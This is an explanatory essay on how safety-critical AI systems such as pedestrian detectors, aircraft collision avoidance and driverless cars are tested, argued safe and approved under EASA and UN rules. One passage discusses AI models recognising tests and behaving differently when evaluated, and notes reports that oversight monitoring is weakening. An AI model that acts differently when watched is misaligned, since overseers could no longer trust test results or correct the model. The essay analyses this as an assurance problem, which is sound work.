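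The test also seems unsuited to very strict limits. Levy and Perl use the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours for the braking system, but the test measures errors per image, so the tester has to convert one into the other. On a bell curve, a value with a one-in-a-billion chance of being exceeded is about six standard deviations from the average. A sample of a few thousand images normally contains nothing that far out, so the tester would be trusting the curve where there are no data to check it.

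The margin for sampling error is a bigger problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that relies on few assumptions and therefore requires large samples. To reduce the margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence, the tester would need about 2.3 billion billion photographs. Testing a million photographs a second would take more than 70,000 years. The braking example describes the procedure but contains no measured results.

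RoMA may work well for looser limits. On small aircraft networks of about 300 neurons, where an exact count is possible, its estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test on a language model with random typing errors, it estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for a product that is allowed to fail one time in 20, but it is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion. The proposal's public decision on acceptable risk looks more valuable than RoMA itself, and an authority could combine that decision with any other test.

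### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. A trained model has no failure rate of its own, because the rate depends on what people give it. Pai defines the failure probability of a fixed model as

P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every input x that the model gets wrong

where P(x) is how often input x occurs in use. The rate can therefore change although the model stays the same. Suppose an image generator spoils one picture in ten if the picture contains writing, and one in 1,000 otherwise. If 5% of the test requests involve writing, it spoils about 0.6% of the pictures and meets a 1% limit. If customers mostly want posters and 30% of their requests involve writing, it spoils about 3%.

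Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a self-driving car may need when its surroundings change. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is just enough to support the claim about human drivers, and the company wants to use it in another city. If the engineers are certain that the car will be no more dangerous there, they need no further tests. If they are 99% sure, they need another 19 million death-free miles, and if they are 80% sure, they need about 170 million. The second city can require more testing than the first because the engineers' belief that it resembles the first city is weaker than the belief they originally had about the car itself.

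Random tests are a particularly poor guide when users are trying to cause failures. Supporting a limit of one sexual deepfake in 10 million pictures would take 30 million test pictures without one. But people who want deepfakes try different wordings until one works, then share that wording.

Correlated errors reduce the effective size of a test. Suppose the 299 pictures come from 30 requests, about ten from each, and every request produces either all good pictures or all bad ones. The test then amounts to only 30 trials, and if none of the pictures are bad, the result supports an upper limit of about one bad picture in ten. Similarly, a million miles driven on the same ten streets provide less evidence than a million miles on varied roads.

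A system that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to do this, but a general-purpose AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Monitoring the model in use could reveal the difference. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that its pre-release model tests indicate that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

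A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it would in real use. In Anthropic's audits of its AI model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice by the model. But as the blogger cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, an assessor cannot use the failure rate in testing to estimate the rate in real use, and running more of the same tests would not help.

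## Safety cases and safeguards where testing is not enough

If tests alone cannot support a claim, the developer has to combine them with other evidence, such as the system's design, the record of its training data and mathematical proofs about its code. A safety case explains how this evidence fits together. Locherer and colleagues divide it into claims about the system, evidence (test reports, records and analyses) and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims.

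The developer starts with one broad claim, usually that the system is acceptably safe, and splits it into narrower claims until evidence can settle each one. The developer must also explain why the narrower claims together establish the broad one.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Take an invented automatic braking system that works only in daylight and at up to 30 miles an hour. An authority has decided that it is acceptably safe if, while switched on, it fails to brake in time for at most one pedestrian in 10,000. The developer makes four narrower claims:

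| Claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| In daylight, the detector finds all but one pedestrian in 10,000 in time | 30,000 test encounters without a late detection | The people who labelled the images skipped anyone half hidden by a parked car |
| The test encounters resemble those the car will have in use | Dates, times and routes of the test drives | No test drive passed a school at closing time |
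| A light sensor switches the system off in the dark and alerts the driver | Tests at dusk and in tunnels | A street lamp above the sensor makes a dark street look bright |
| The controller brakes in time once the detector reports a pedestrian | Analysis of the code and tests of the brakes | The road is wet |

The light sensor keeps the system off at night, so the car relies on the detector only in conditions like those of the tests. The detector almost always finds the pedestrian in those conditions, and the controller then brakes. If the developer left out the claim about the light sensor, the car could still hit someone after dark even if the other three claims were true.

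The case also depends on assumptions, for example that the camera lens is clean and the brakes are in good condition. A developer has to support a claim with evidence but only has to state an assumption, so an assessor should check whether the developer has listed any hard-to-support claims as assumptions.

Safety engineers call a doubt that would overturn a claim a "defeater". The developer can answer it with new evidence, change the system or make a weaker claim. To answer the doubt about the labels, the developer might have the test images labelled again, this time including half-hidden people. If the detector found four of them too late, the 30,000 encounters support only the weaker claim that it fails at most about once in 3,300 encounters. The developer then has to improve the detector and repeat the test, or ask the authority to accept a higher failure rate.

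Splitting a claim into smaller ones makes it easier to check but doesn't make it more certain. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the four claims may be only about 80% sure that all of them are true, because each could fail in different circumstances.

### What the standards require

Locherer and colleagues name three documents on AI and safety that call for a safety argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists the topics that a safety case must cover and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no road test. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, calls for an argument about a vehicle's AI components and outlines one in an annex.

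The third document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is a technical report, so it can only give advice. It sorts AI technology into classes by how well the existing functional safety standards fit. Developers can apply those standards to class I technology. The standards are not enough for class II, but developers can identify the properties the system needs and find other methods to achieve them. No such methods are known for class III. A network that detects pedestrians probably belongs in class II at best.

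Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Machinery Regulation requires a safety case, but Locherer and colleagues consider one the best way for a notified body to judge AI in machinery. Their main concern is the assessor's limited time, so they want an "efficient" argument that the assessor can check piece by piece without retesting the whole system. They wrote before the July 2026 amendment changed how the two laws apply to machines, but this proposal doesn't depend on the old rules.

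A safety case needs precise claims. An assessor can check "the detector finds 95% of stop signs within 80 metres" against a test report, but not "the detector is reliable". The assessor must also understand the model and the assumptions behind it. Locherer and colleagues therefore encourage developers to start with simple models and small networks, and to share a catalogue of which models have worked for which tasks. This advice is hard to follow for a pedestrian detector, because recognising people in street scenes usually takes a large network. They compare the idea with the legal requirements but don't test it in a real assessment, so it is unclear how much time it would save an assessor.

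Locherer and colleagues also warn about fixed tests. A standard test for a sensor that protects workers may require it to detect a black cylinder. A network could learn to recognise the cylinder perfectly and still miss people. They suggest the certification body could create its own realistic test data and keep it secret from the developer.

After approval, measurements called safety performance indicators can show whether a claim still holds. In one example, an indicator raises an alarm if a detector misses a person in five successive images. Recognizing such a miss requires other evidence that the person was there, such as data from a second sensor or later images in which the detector finds them.

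### Trusting the network or guarding it

The developer of the braking system could try to make the detector itself good enough, with better data, more tests and closer analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "trustworthiness" perspective. They prefer the "dependability" perspective, in which developers expect the network to be wrong sometimes and add simpler parts that prevent harm when it is. Many designs combine the two.

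A guard checks an AI system while it runs and intervenes if something is wrong. Suppose a neural network flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can compare the drone's position with the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the drone crosses it. The assessor then has to understand the guard almost completely but can largely ignore how the network steers.

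Sometimes a change to the product makes a simple guard possible. An autonomous shuttle bus that shares the road with pedestrians needs sophisticated perception, but the same bus on its own track doesn't. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a nuclear reactor, whose protection system needs only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and no detailed picture of the core.

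Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such architectures in the company and government safety frameworks for advanced AI that they examined. Those frameworks relied on weaker methods, such as having testers try to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model. They compare this to a fox guarding the henhouse, because the model whose behaviour is in doubt is also the safeguard.

### Why a car's guard is hard to keep simple

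A guard for a driverless car needs data on where the pedestrians are, and it is no help if that data comes from the network it is supposed to check. The same is true of the depot vans' emergency braking.

Developers can instead give the guard a simpler system of its own, like the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. Engineers can check such a system with conventional methods, but it prevents only some crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which the emergency braking of the time helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. They also cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and driverless cars may crash in other ways too. A guard that covered more of these situations would need to recognise more of its surroundings and would probably brake unnecessarily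 more often.

A second neural network could recognise more, but it would be as hard to certify as the system it guards. If two networks each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 100 million. But if a tenth of the people missed by one network are hard for any camera to see, such as someone in dark clothes in heavy rain, both will miss at least one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby see no practical way to show that the errors of two such systems are independent.

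A guard can also work with less information. The main system has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, while a guard could treat everything as an object and keep well away from it. In the Uber crash, the changing labels would have affected such a guard less. But it might brake for steam or a plastic bag, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that current methods could provide convincing assurance even for this simpler kind of perception.

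They suggest several layers of protection, as in nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a second system intervenes if the plant approaches its limits, and a thoroughly checked shutdown system is the last resort. In a car, the first two layers could use different neural networks and the last could be conventional emergency braking. The extra network would make sudden braking rarer, but it would not fill the gaps in the emergency braking. If both networks miss a pedestrian at a junction, the emergency braking may not stop the car either.

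### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities put more emphasis on how developers build and check the network itself. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes EASA's learning assurance as all the planned steps taken to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model has to meet its requirements and cope with new inputs and small disturbances.

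Existing software standards are a poor fit for neural networks. They require testers to show, for example, that their tests have run every part of the code, which helps find forgotten or unused code in a conventional program. In a neural network, almost every input uses every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to design to code, then up the right side, checking each stage against the one opposite. EASA adds a second V for learning, making the diagram a W. Developers first write requirements for the system and the data. They collect and check the data, train the model and verify it. Then they transfer the model to the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because that computer is usually less powerful and may give slightly different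 results. Finally, they test the complete system against the original requirements.

EASA limited its early guidance to models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency also said it would initially reject applications that use machine learning in parts at DAL A or B, the two strictest development assurance levels. Developers cannot avoid this restriction just by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system, because the network must meet the full requirements of the level assigned to it.

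EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn this approach into detailed specifications. It covers AI that assists or works with people but leaves out more independent systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA told the trade publication Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it had deliberately limited how critical an AI system may be at first. The proposal also bans learning in service. Developers must train an updated model on the ground and introduce it through a controlled change. This makes the safety case much easier to maintain, because the model in the aircraft is still the one the assessor examined.

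These specifications are not yet in force. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal has to apply the general requirements to each area of aviation.

The industry standard that would supply the technical detail is also late. European and American committees are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, described a draft limited to DAL C and below and to models that do not learn in service. The committees were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026.

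The US Federal Aviation Administration has started with individual products instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company chose it as a trial because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation, which puts it at DAL D. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the agency agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing rules. This approach produces a usable precedent sooner, but a precedent for altitude advice offers little guidance for certifying a network whose errors could bring down an aircraft.

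### A network with a table of its mistakes

For one kind of problem, developers can check every answer a neural network will give. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Engineers can calculate the best advice for many situations in advance and store it in a table. For ACAS X, a new generation of these systems, even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less memory, but it gets some entries wrong.

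A safety net corrects those entries. After training, a program runs the network on every situation in the original table and stores the right answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if the current situation isn't among them. The developers train and test the network on the same data, which is normally a serious mistake but does no harm here because the data include every situation the system has to answer.

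Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend.

| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
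| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Time per answer on an ordinary processor | 0.02 milliseconds | 0.05 milliseconds |

Both systems would fit on current aircraft computers, and both run far faster than the required one answer per second. However, the memory saving is less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB table, which belongs to a much larger system. A plain list of the right answers for the simplified climbing system, at one byte each, would take only about 35 MiB, less than a sixth the size of its safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink that safety net to about 20 MiB, but say that a version for the real ACAS X would be considerably larger than their demonstration.

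The guarantee of correct answers applies only to the situations in the table. In the turning system, these are 9 degrees apart in direction and, at long range, up to 8,000 feet apart in distance. The system rounds every real situation to the nearest one in the table, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by rounding. The turning system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

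Even so, Christensen and colleagues argue that the complete check satisfies several of EASA's objectives for learning assurance. One of these objectives requires developers to quantify how much worse a network may perform on new inputs. Statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful for large networks, whereas a safety net makes no errors on any entry in its table.

The work is a demonstration on a workstation, not a certified product. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier work that fitted machine learning into conventional methods up to DAL C, for example to recognise runway signs. Wrong collision advice could be catastrophic, so a real system would probably need a stricter level than the draft standard allows. Checking every answer is one of the better arguments for raising that limit. But this check requires a table of right answers, and nobody can write one for every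 image a car's camera might take.

### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has a property for every input in a given range. Consider one neuron that outputs the larger of 2a − b and zero. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. A program can calculate such ranges for each layer of the network, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is higher than the highest possible score for any other answer, the network will answer "pedestrian" for every input in the range.

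The ranges usually become too wide in large networks, so this method can fail to prove something that is true. Exact methods must consider whether each neuron of this type outputs zero. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. In 2017 a program called Reluplex avoided examining most of them and proved ten properties of early collision avoidance networks. According to Christensen and colleagues, its computing time still grows exponentially with the size of the network, and a later comparison found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

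For a pedestrian detector, such a proof might show that changing the brightness of each pixel in one particular photograph by up to 1% cannot make the detector miss the pedestrian. It would not show that the detector recognises pedestrians in general, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

Ordinary code is a much better subject for proof. A guard that brakes for an obstacle needs to know the distance the car takes to stop:

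d = vt + v²/2b

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration. At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 15.5 metres. Engineers can prove that for every possible speed and measured distance, the code orders full braking in time according to this formula.

The proof holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. On a wet road the deceleration might be only 4 metres per second squared, and the car would need about 25 metres to stop. If the guard began braking at 15.5 metres, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 20 miles an hour, even though the code did exactly what the engineers had proved it would do.

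Proofs about code have traditionally taken a lot of labor. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs, which could greatly reduce this labor. Such a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a narrower property than braking in time, but a guard needs it too. If such proofs become easy to produce, assessors could reasonably demand them for guards where they now accept tests.

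Cheaper proofs may not prevent many accidents, though. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that were wrong or left out a hazard. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight control function pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, and the developers had not dealt with the possibility of that sensor failing. A proof that the code met its requirements would not have revealed the problem.

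### Arguments written to persuade

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that this encourages confirmation bias. Someone trying to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook or explain away evidence against it. Structuring the safety case clearly doesn't prevent this, and may make a weak argument look more convincing.

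Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had recently been completed. In 2009 an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger and had left many of the hazards they did list unresolved. People involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

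Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written with the people who operate the aircraft, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to draw attention to what could go wrong. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby include a similar step in their method, Assurance 2.0, which requires reviewers to challenge the argument and look for defeaters, or reasons it might be wrong. The developer may stop only when no remaining doubt could realistically change the conclusion.

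For the pedestrian detector, this could mean paying a separate team to find pedestrians it misses, and publishing the team's doubts alongside the developer's answers. The team needs enough time and expertise, and its pay should not depend on the product's approval. Even then, it can raise only the doubts its members think of. Before the Cruise accident, such a team might well have asked about children, rain and darkness, but not about what the car would do with a person trapped underneath it.

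## Certifying automated driving

From early 2027, a company that wants to sell a driverless car will be able to submit its safety case to a public authority under rules that many countries share. The UN's vehicle forum adopted these rules, UN Regulation No. 185, on 24 June 2026, together with a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 takes effect on 30 January 2027 unless too many countries object. According to the United Nations notice, it will not apply in any country that objects.

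There are two texts because there are two treaties. Parties to a 1958 treaty recognise one another's type approvals, and they will use Regulation No. 185. The United States and China belong only to a 1998 treaty, which has no shared approvals. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to that treaty should start working an agreed text into its national law, and must give written reasons if it decides it cannot.

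Both texts start at Level 3 automation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person behind the wheel may look away but must take over when the car signals. Systems that only assist a driver are outside the scope, even if they steer, brake and change lanes. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, according to its index page on GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. These rules, published on EUR-Lex, also require documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

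### From application to approval

Suppose a company seeks approval for a driverless taxi that will operate in one city, at up to 40 miles an hour and never in snow.

The authority audits the company as well as the car. The company must have a safety management system, meaning a fixed way of finding, reducing and tracking risks. This system has to cover stages from development and production to monitoring on the road (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority should check that the company's safety policy describes, among other things, how it organises responsibility for safety and involves its staff.

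Some proposed edits to that guidance would make the audit easier to pass. One would delete the expectation that companies develop their staff's competence, and instead have the auditor check whether training plans exist. Another would drop the word "effective" from a sentence about communication channels. The taxi company could then pass with written plans that nobody follows. The Nimrod was unsafe despite the extensive paperwork behind its safety case.

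The next step is the safety case, which has three parts according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group that commented section by section on the draft Global Technical Regulation. The company describes the system, sets out its safety concept and argues from evidence that the system is safe. For the taxi, the description would specify the streets, speeds and weather. The safety concept might be that the car pulls over if a sensor fails, and the company would have to show with evidence that the car can do so from every lane it uses.

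Someone independent must also review the case. The draft left open whether that person must come from outside the company, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to allow employees from a separate part of the organisation, as ISO 26262 does. It argues that outside reviewers are scarce and would see trade secrets. But those employees' salaries depend on the same product, and a driverless taxi has no driver to make up for a mistake that the reviewer lets through.

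*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) explains that the evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, because no single method is enough. In a simulator, the company can have a child step out from behind a van in thousands of slightly different ways. Repeating a few of these scenes on a track, with a dummy, shows whether the real brakes and cameras behave as they did in the simulation. Road trials reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate.

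The draft requires the company to show that its simulator is credible, and it also covers the qualifications of individual staff who work on it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls this extremely prescriptive. The criticism is fair for the staff requirements, since a well-qualified engineer can still build a bad simulator. Scrutiny of the simulator itself is easier to defend, because even a million simulated miles are weak evidence of safety if the simulator models rain incorrectly.

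If the taxi crashes during road trials, a proposal from the engineering society SAE International would require the company to find the root cause. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Clarification on crash causation* (2026), a company whose system played a part in the crash would have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with the cause. That may be hard for an "end-to-end" system, in which one AI model does everything from reading the camera images to deciding where to steer. If the system has separate parts, engineers can see whether the detector missed the pedestrian or the planner failed to respond to her, but with a single model they may have only the images and the steering command. Japan raised this problem in an October paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, and has proposed discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

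The authority then assesses the management system, the test tools and the safety case, and can run confirmatory tests. If it approves the taxi, other parties to the 1958 treaty recognise the approval, though local traffic and taxi laws still apply. According to the session reports on the GlobalAutoRegs page, Switzerland asked during the drafting whether a paragraph on the authorities' competence also applied to countries that only receive an approval, and Britain answered that it applied only to the authority granting one. The safety of a taxi can therefore depend on the competence of a foreign authority.

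According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain in September listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment instructions, and assessment instructions that match no requirement. Authorities have to improvise in these cases, and may do so differently. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the draft global text also lacks a timetable for a decision and a procedure for appeals.

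### A competent and careful driver

The regulation's overall standard is that the system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".

The second part requires more than matching the average driver. About three in ten road deaths in the United States happen in crashes involving a drunk driver, and others involve tired or texting drivers. The average death rate that Kalra and Paddock used for their mileage estimates includes all of these drivers, so a car that only equals it is less safe than a careful driver. Nobody knows exactly how much less safe, because official statistics don't separate miles driven carefully from the rest.

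The first part matters when a system does well overall but repeatedly makes one kind of mistake. A taxi fleet could cause fewer total injuries than careful drivers and still drive into flooded underpasses that any person would avoid. An authority could justifiably call that risk unreasonable, since the company could remove it.

Neither part sets a numerical threshold. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the human benchmark has no objective criteria, and cites NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for such standards do not yet exist. For now, the Alliance would rely on freedom from unreasonable risk, which it considers more workable. That is an odd remedy, because ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by society's moral concepts, which are even harder to measure than a careful driver's braking.

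One of two rival ways to make the human benchmark concrete is to build a reference driver, a mathematical model of how a careful person reacts, and put it in the same simulated situations as the automated system. UN Regulation No. 157, a 2021 rule for Level 3 systems on motorways, uses this approach. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study from the European Commission's research centre, the rule provides two models for three types of motorway event. The models separate crashes the system must prevent from those nobody could expect it to prevent.

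In the first of these models, the driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 miles an hour when a car doing 35 moves into its lane. The gap initially shrinks by 11.2 metres every second. With the reference driver, it would shrink by about 13 metres before braking starts, 6 more while the braking builds up, and 5 more before the two speeds match. The total is about 24 metres. If the other car cut in 30 metres ahead, the automated car must avoid a collision. If it cut in 20 metres ahead, the reference driver would also have crashed, so a collision would not count as preventable.

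This reading gives an assessor a clear answer, but the answer is only as reliable as the model. If the reference driver reacts too slowly, the assessor would excuse crashes that a careful person could avoid. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines how competent and careful the two models are. Modelling a driver who crosses a busy junction among cyclists is also much harder than modelling one who brakes on a motorway.

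The other reading is a set of required behaviours, such as giving way at crossings, keeping a safe distance and slowing down where people may be hidden. An assessor checks whether the car does these things, without comparing it to a simulated human driver.

The two readings can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the taxi is driving at 30 miles an hour past a row of parked vans when a child steps out 14 metres ahead. A reference driver with the reaction times above would travel more than 15 metres before braking, so the collision would count as unpreventable and the taxi would pass, though it would fail under a rule that requires slowing down beside parked vans. At 15 miles an hour, the same reference driver would stop in less than 13 metres and the child would be unhurt. A model of emergency braking covers only the response to an emergency, but a careful person avoids many emergencies by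 acting before they start. A better model could include that caution, but somebody would have to decide how much a careful driver slows down for a parked van.

Required behaviours have the opposite weakness, because they cover only the situations that somebody thought to list.

Britain proposed in May that the official guidance should name both readings, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A fuller proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats neither reading as better, lets manufacturers combine them and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the benchmark in view of national differences. The manufacturer would then choose how to apply the benchmark and also supply the measurements, and the authority would have to judge whether the choice was fair. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical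 Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance, which is after Regulation No. 185 takes effect, so the first applicants may have to do without it.

### Why there are few pass marks

The drafters deliberately left out fixed pass marks. According to the GlobalAutoRegs page, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line" measure of performance.

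There are good reasons for this. A fixed set of tests would suit some vehicles badly, because a motorway lorry and a city taxi face different dangers. Developers could also train a system to pass known tests, as Locherer and colleagues feared with the black cylinder. And no practical number of test drives could establish the death rate the benchmark implies.

The drawback is that companies don't know when they have done enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many, which in its view creates an infinite test space. A public authority could partly address this complaint by publishing its decisions, so that later applicants could see what had been enough, but confidentiality makes that difficult.

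A few requirements are absolute. The draft global text requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS" (automated driving system) "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers this unachievable, because sensors get dirty, other people behave unpredictably and a car needs room to stop. How strict the requirement is depends largely on what "cause" means. If a driver runs a red light and hits an automated taxi, the taxi's driving did not cause the collision. It probably did if the taxi hit a pedestrian because mud covered its camera, since the company should have made the car stop when the camera was blocked. A strict reading seems defensible for failures like the muddy camera, but it would be unfair to apply it to every unlucky collision that a perfect driver might have avoided.

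### The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised

Authorities in Europe already have experience with a less automated system. On 10 April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD ("Full Self-Driving") Supervised, which takes over many driving tasks while a person watches. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* states that a car with this system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. RDW therefore approved the system under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, rather than under the rules for automated driving.

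Tesla also needed an exemption for features that the existing rules did not permit. Article 39 of the EU's type approval law allows such exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. According to RDW, Ford obtained approval for its hands-free motorway system, BlueCruise, under the same article.

The work took more than 18 months. RDW described the evidence in a later statement, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June. Tesla supplied data from test vehicles that had driven in Europe with the system. RDW compared these data with data from the newest Tesla models without FSD Supervised that comply with European safety rules. It examined how Tesla had collected the data and whether they were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's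 statistical analysis.

RDW also tested the system with its own equipment in more than 1,000 test runs. It reports more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and in extreme weather.

The assessment used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD Supervised in Europe. RDW mentions this figure in its account of its own tests, but most of the distance must have come from Tesla's vehicles, because RDW would have had to average 600 kilometres an hour to drive that far in about 3,000 hours. The statement also includes the 24 million kilometres that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system drove in the Netherlands after the approval, which played no part in the decision.

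Comparing new Teslas with and without the system was sensible. Both groups have similar brakes, crash protection and emergency functions, so the comparison isolates the system's effect better than one with old cars of every make would. But the results also depend on who drives and where. The system would look safer than it is if trained test drivers supervised it while ordinary owners drove the other cars, or if the test vehicles spent more time on easy roads. RDW does not explain whether or how it corrected for such differences.

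The distance also limits what the comparison can show. At the rates American drivers report, 1.8 million kilometres would produce about two crashes and one injury. A system that crashed twice as often could easily have no more than two crashes over that distance. Either the analysis relied on milder events, such as hard braking, or it could have detected only a very large difference in crashes.

Outsiders cannot tell which, because the two statements contain no crash counts, error margins or list of the events compared. RDW explains that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it and that it cannot always give details. Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason to withhold source code, but hardly a reason to withhold crash counts.

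In its first statement, RDW said that strict driver monitoring makes the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In the second, it called the system "at least as safe as" them. The weaker claim is closer to what Article 39 requires and easier to support. However, it still compares FSD Supervised with other assistance systems, while the data described came from Teslas without FSD Supervised. RDW does not explain how that data supports the comparison.

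Since the approval, RDW has reported no "relevant incidents" in the 24 million kilometres driven, though it does not define the term. This is useful evidence against a gross defect, but the distance, about 15 million miles, is roughly a twentieth of the death-free driving that Kalra and Paddock would require before calling a car no worse than human drivers. For now, Tesla must report monthly instead of yearly.

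The April approval was valid only in the Netherlands. To extend it to the whole EU, RDW has to apply to the European Commission, and the member states then vote in a committee. RDW describes the threshold as a majority, which under the EU's procedure for such votes means 55% of the states with 65% of the population. In the meantime, each of the other states can accept the Dutch approval on its own roads. If the Commission refuses the extension, the Dutch approval ends six months later.

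### What the word "assistance" changes

If Tesla had sought approval for the same software as an automated driving system, it would have had to show that the car drives at least as well as a competent and careful person. For an assistance system, the authority approves the combination of software and human driver. Regulation No. 171 (EUR-Lex) classes assistance systems as Level 2, which means they can do only part of the driving, and sets minimum requirements for them.

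Software can be less reliable when a driver is there to correct its mistakes. For illustration, suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles, and the driver corrects 99 mistakes out of 100. The car and driver together then fail once every 100,000 miles. Without a driver, the software would have to make 100 times fewer dangerous mistakes to be as safe. ISO 26262 similarly treats an attentive driver as a reason to lower the ASIL.

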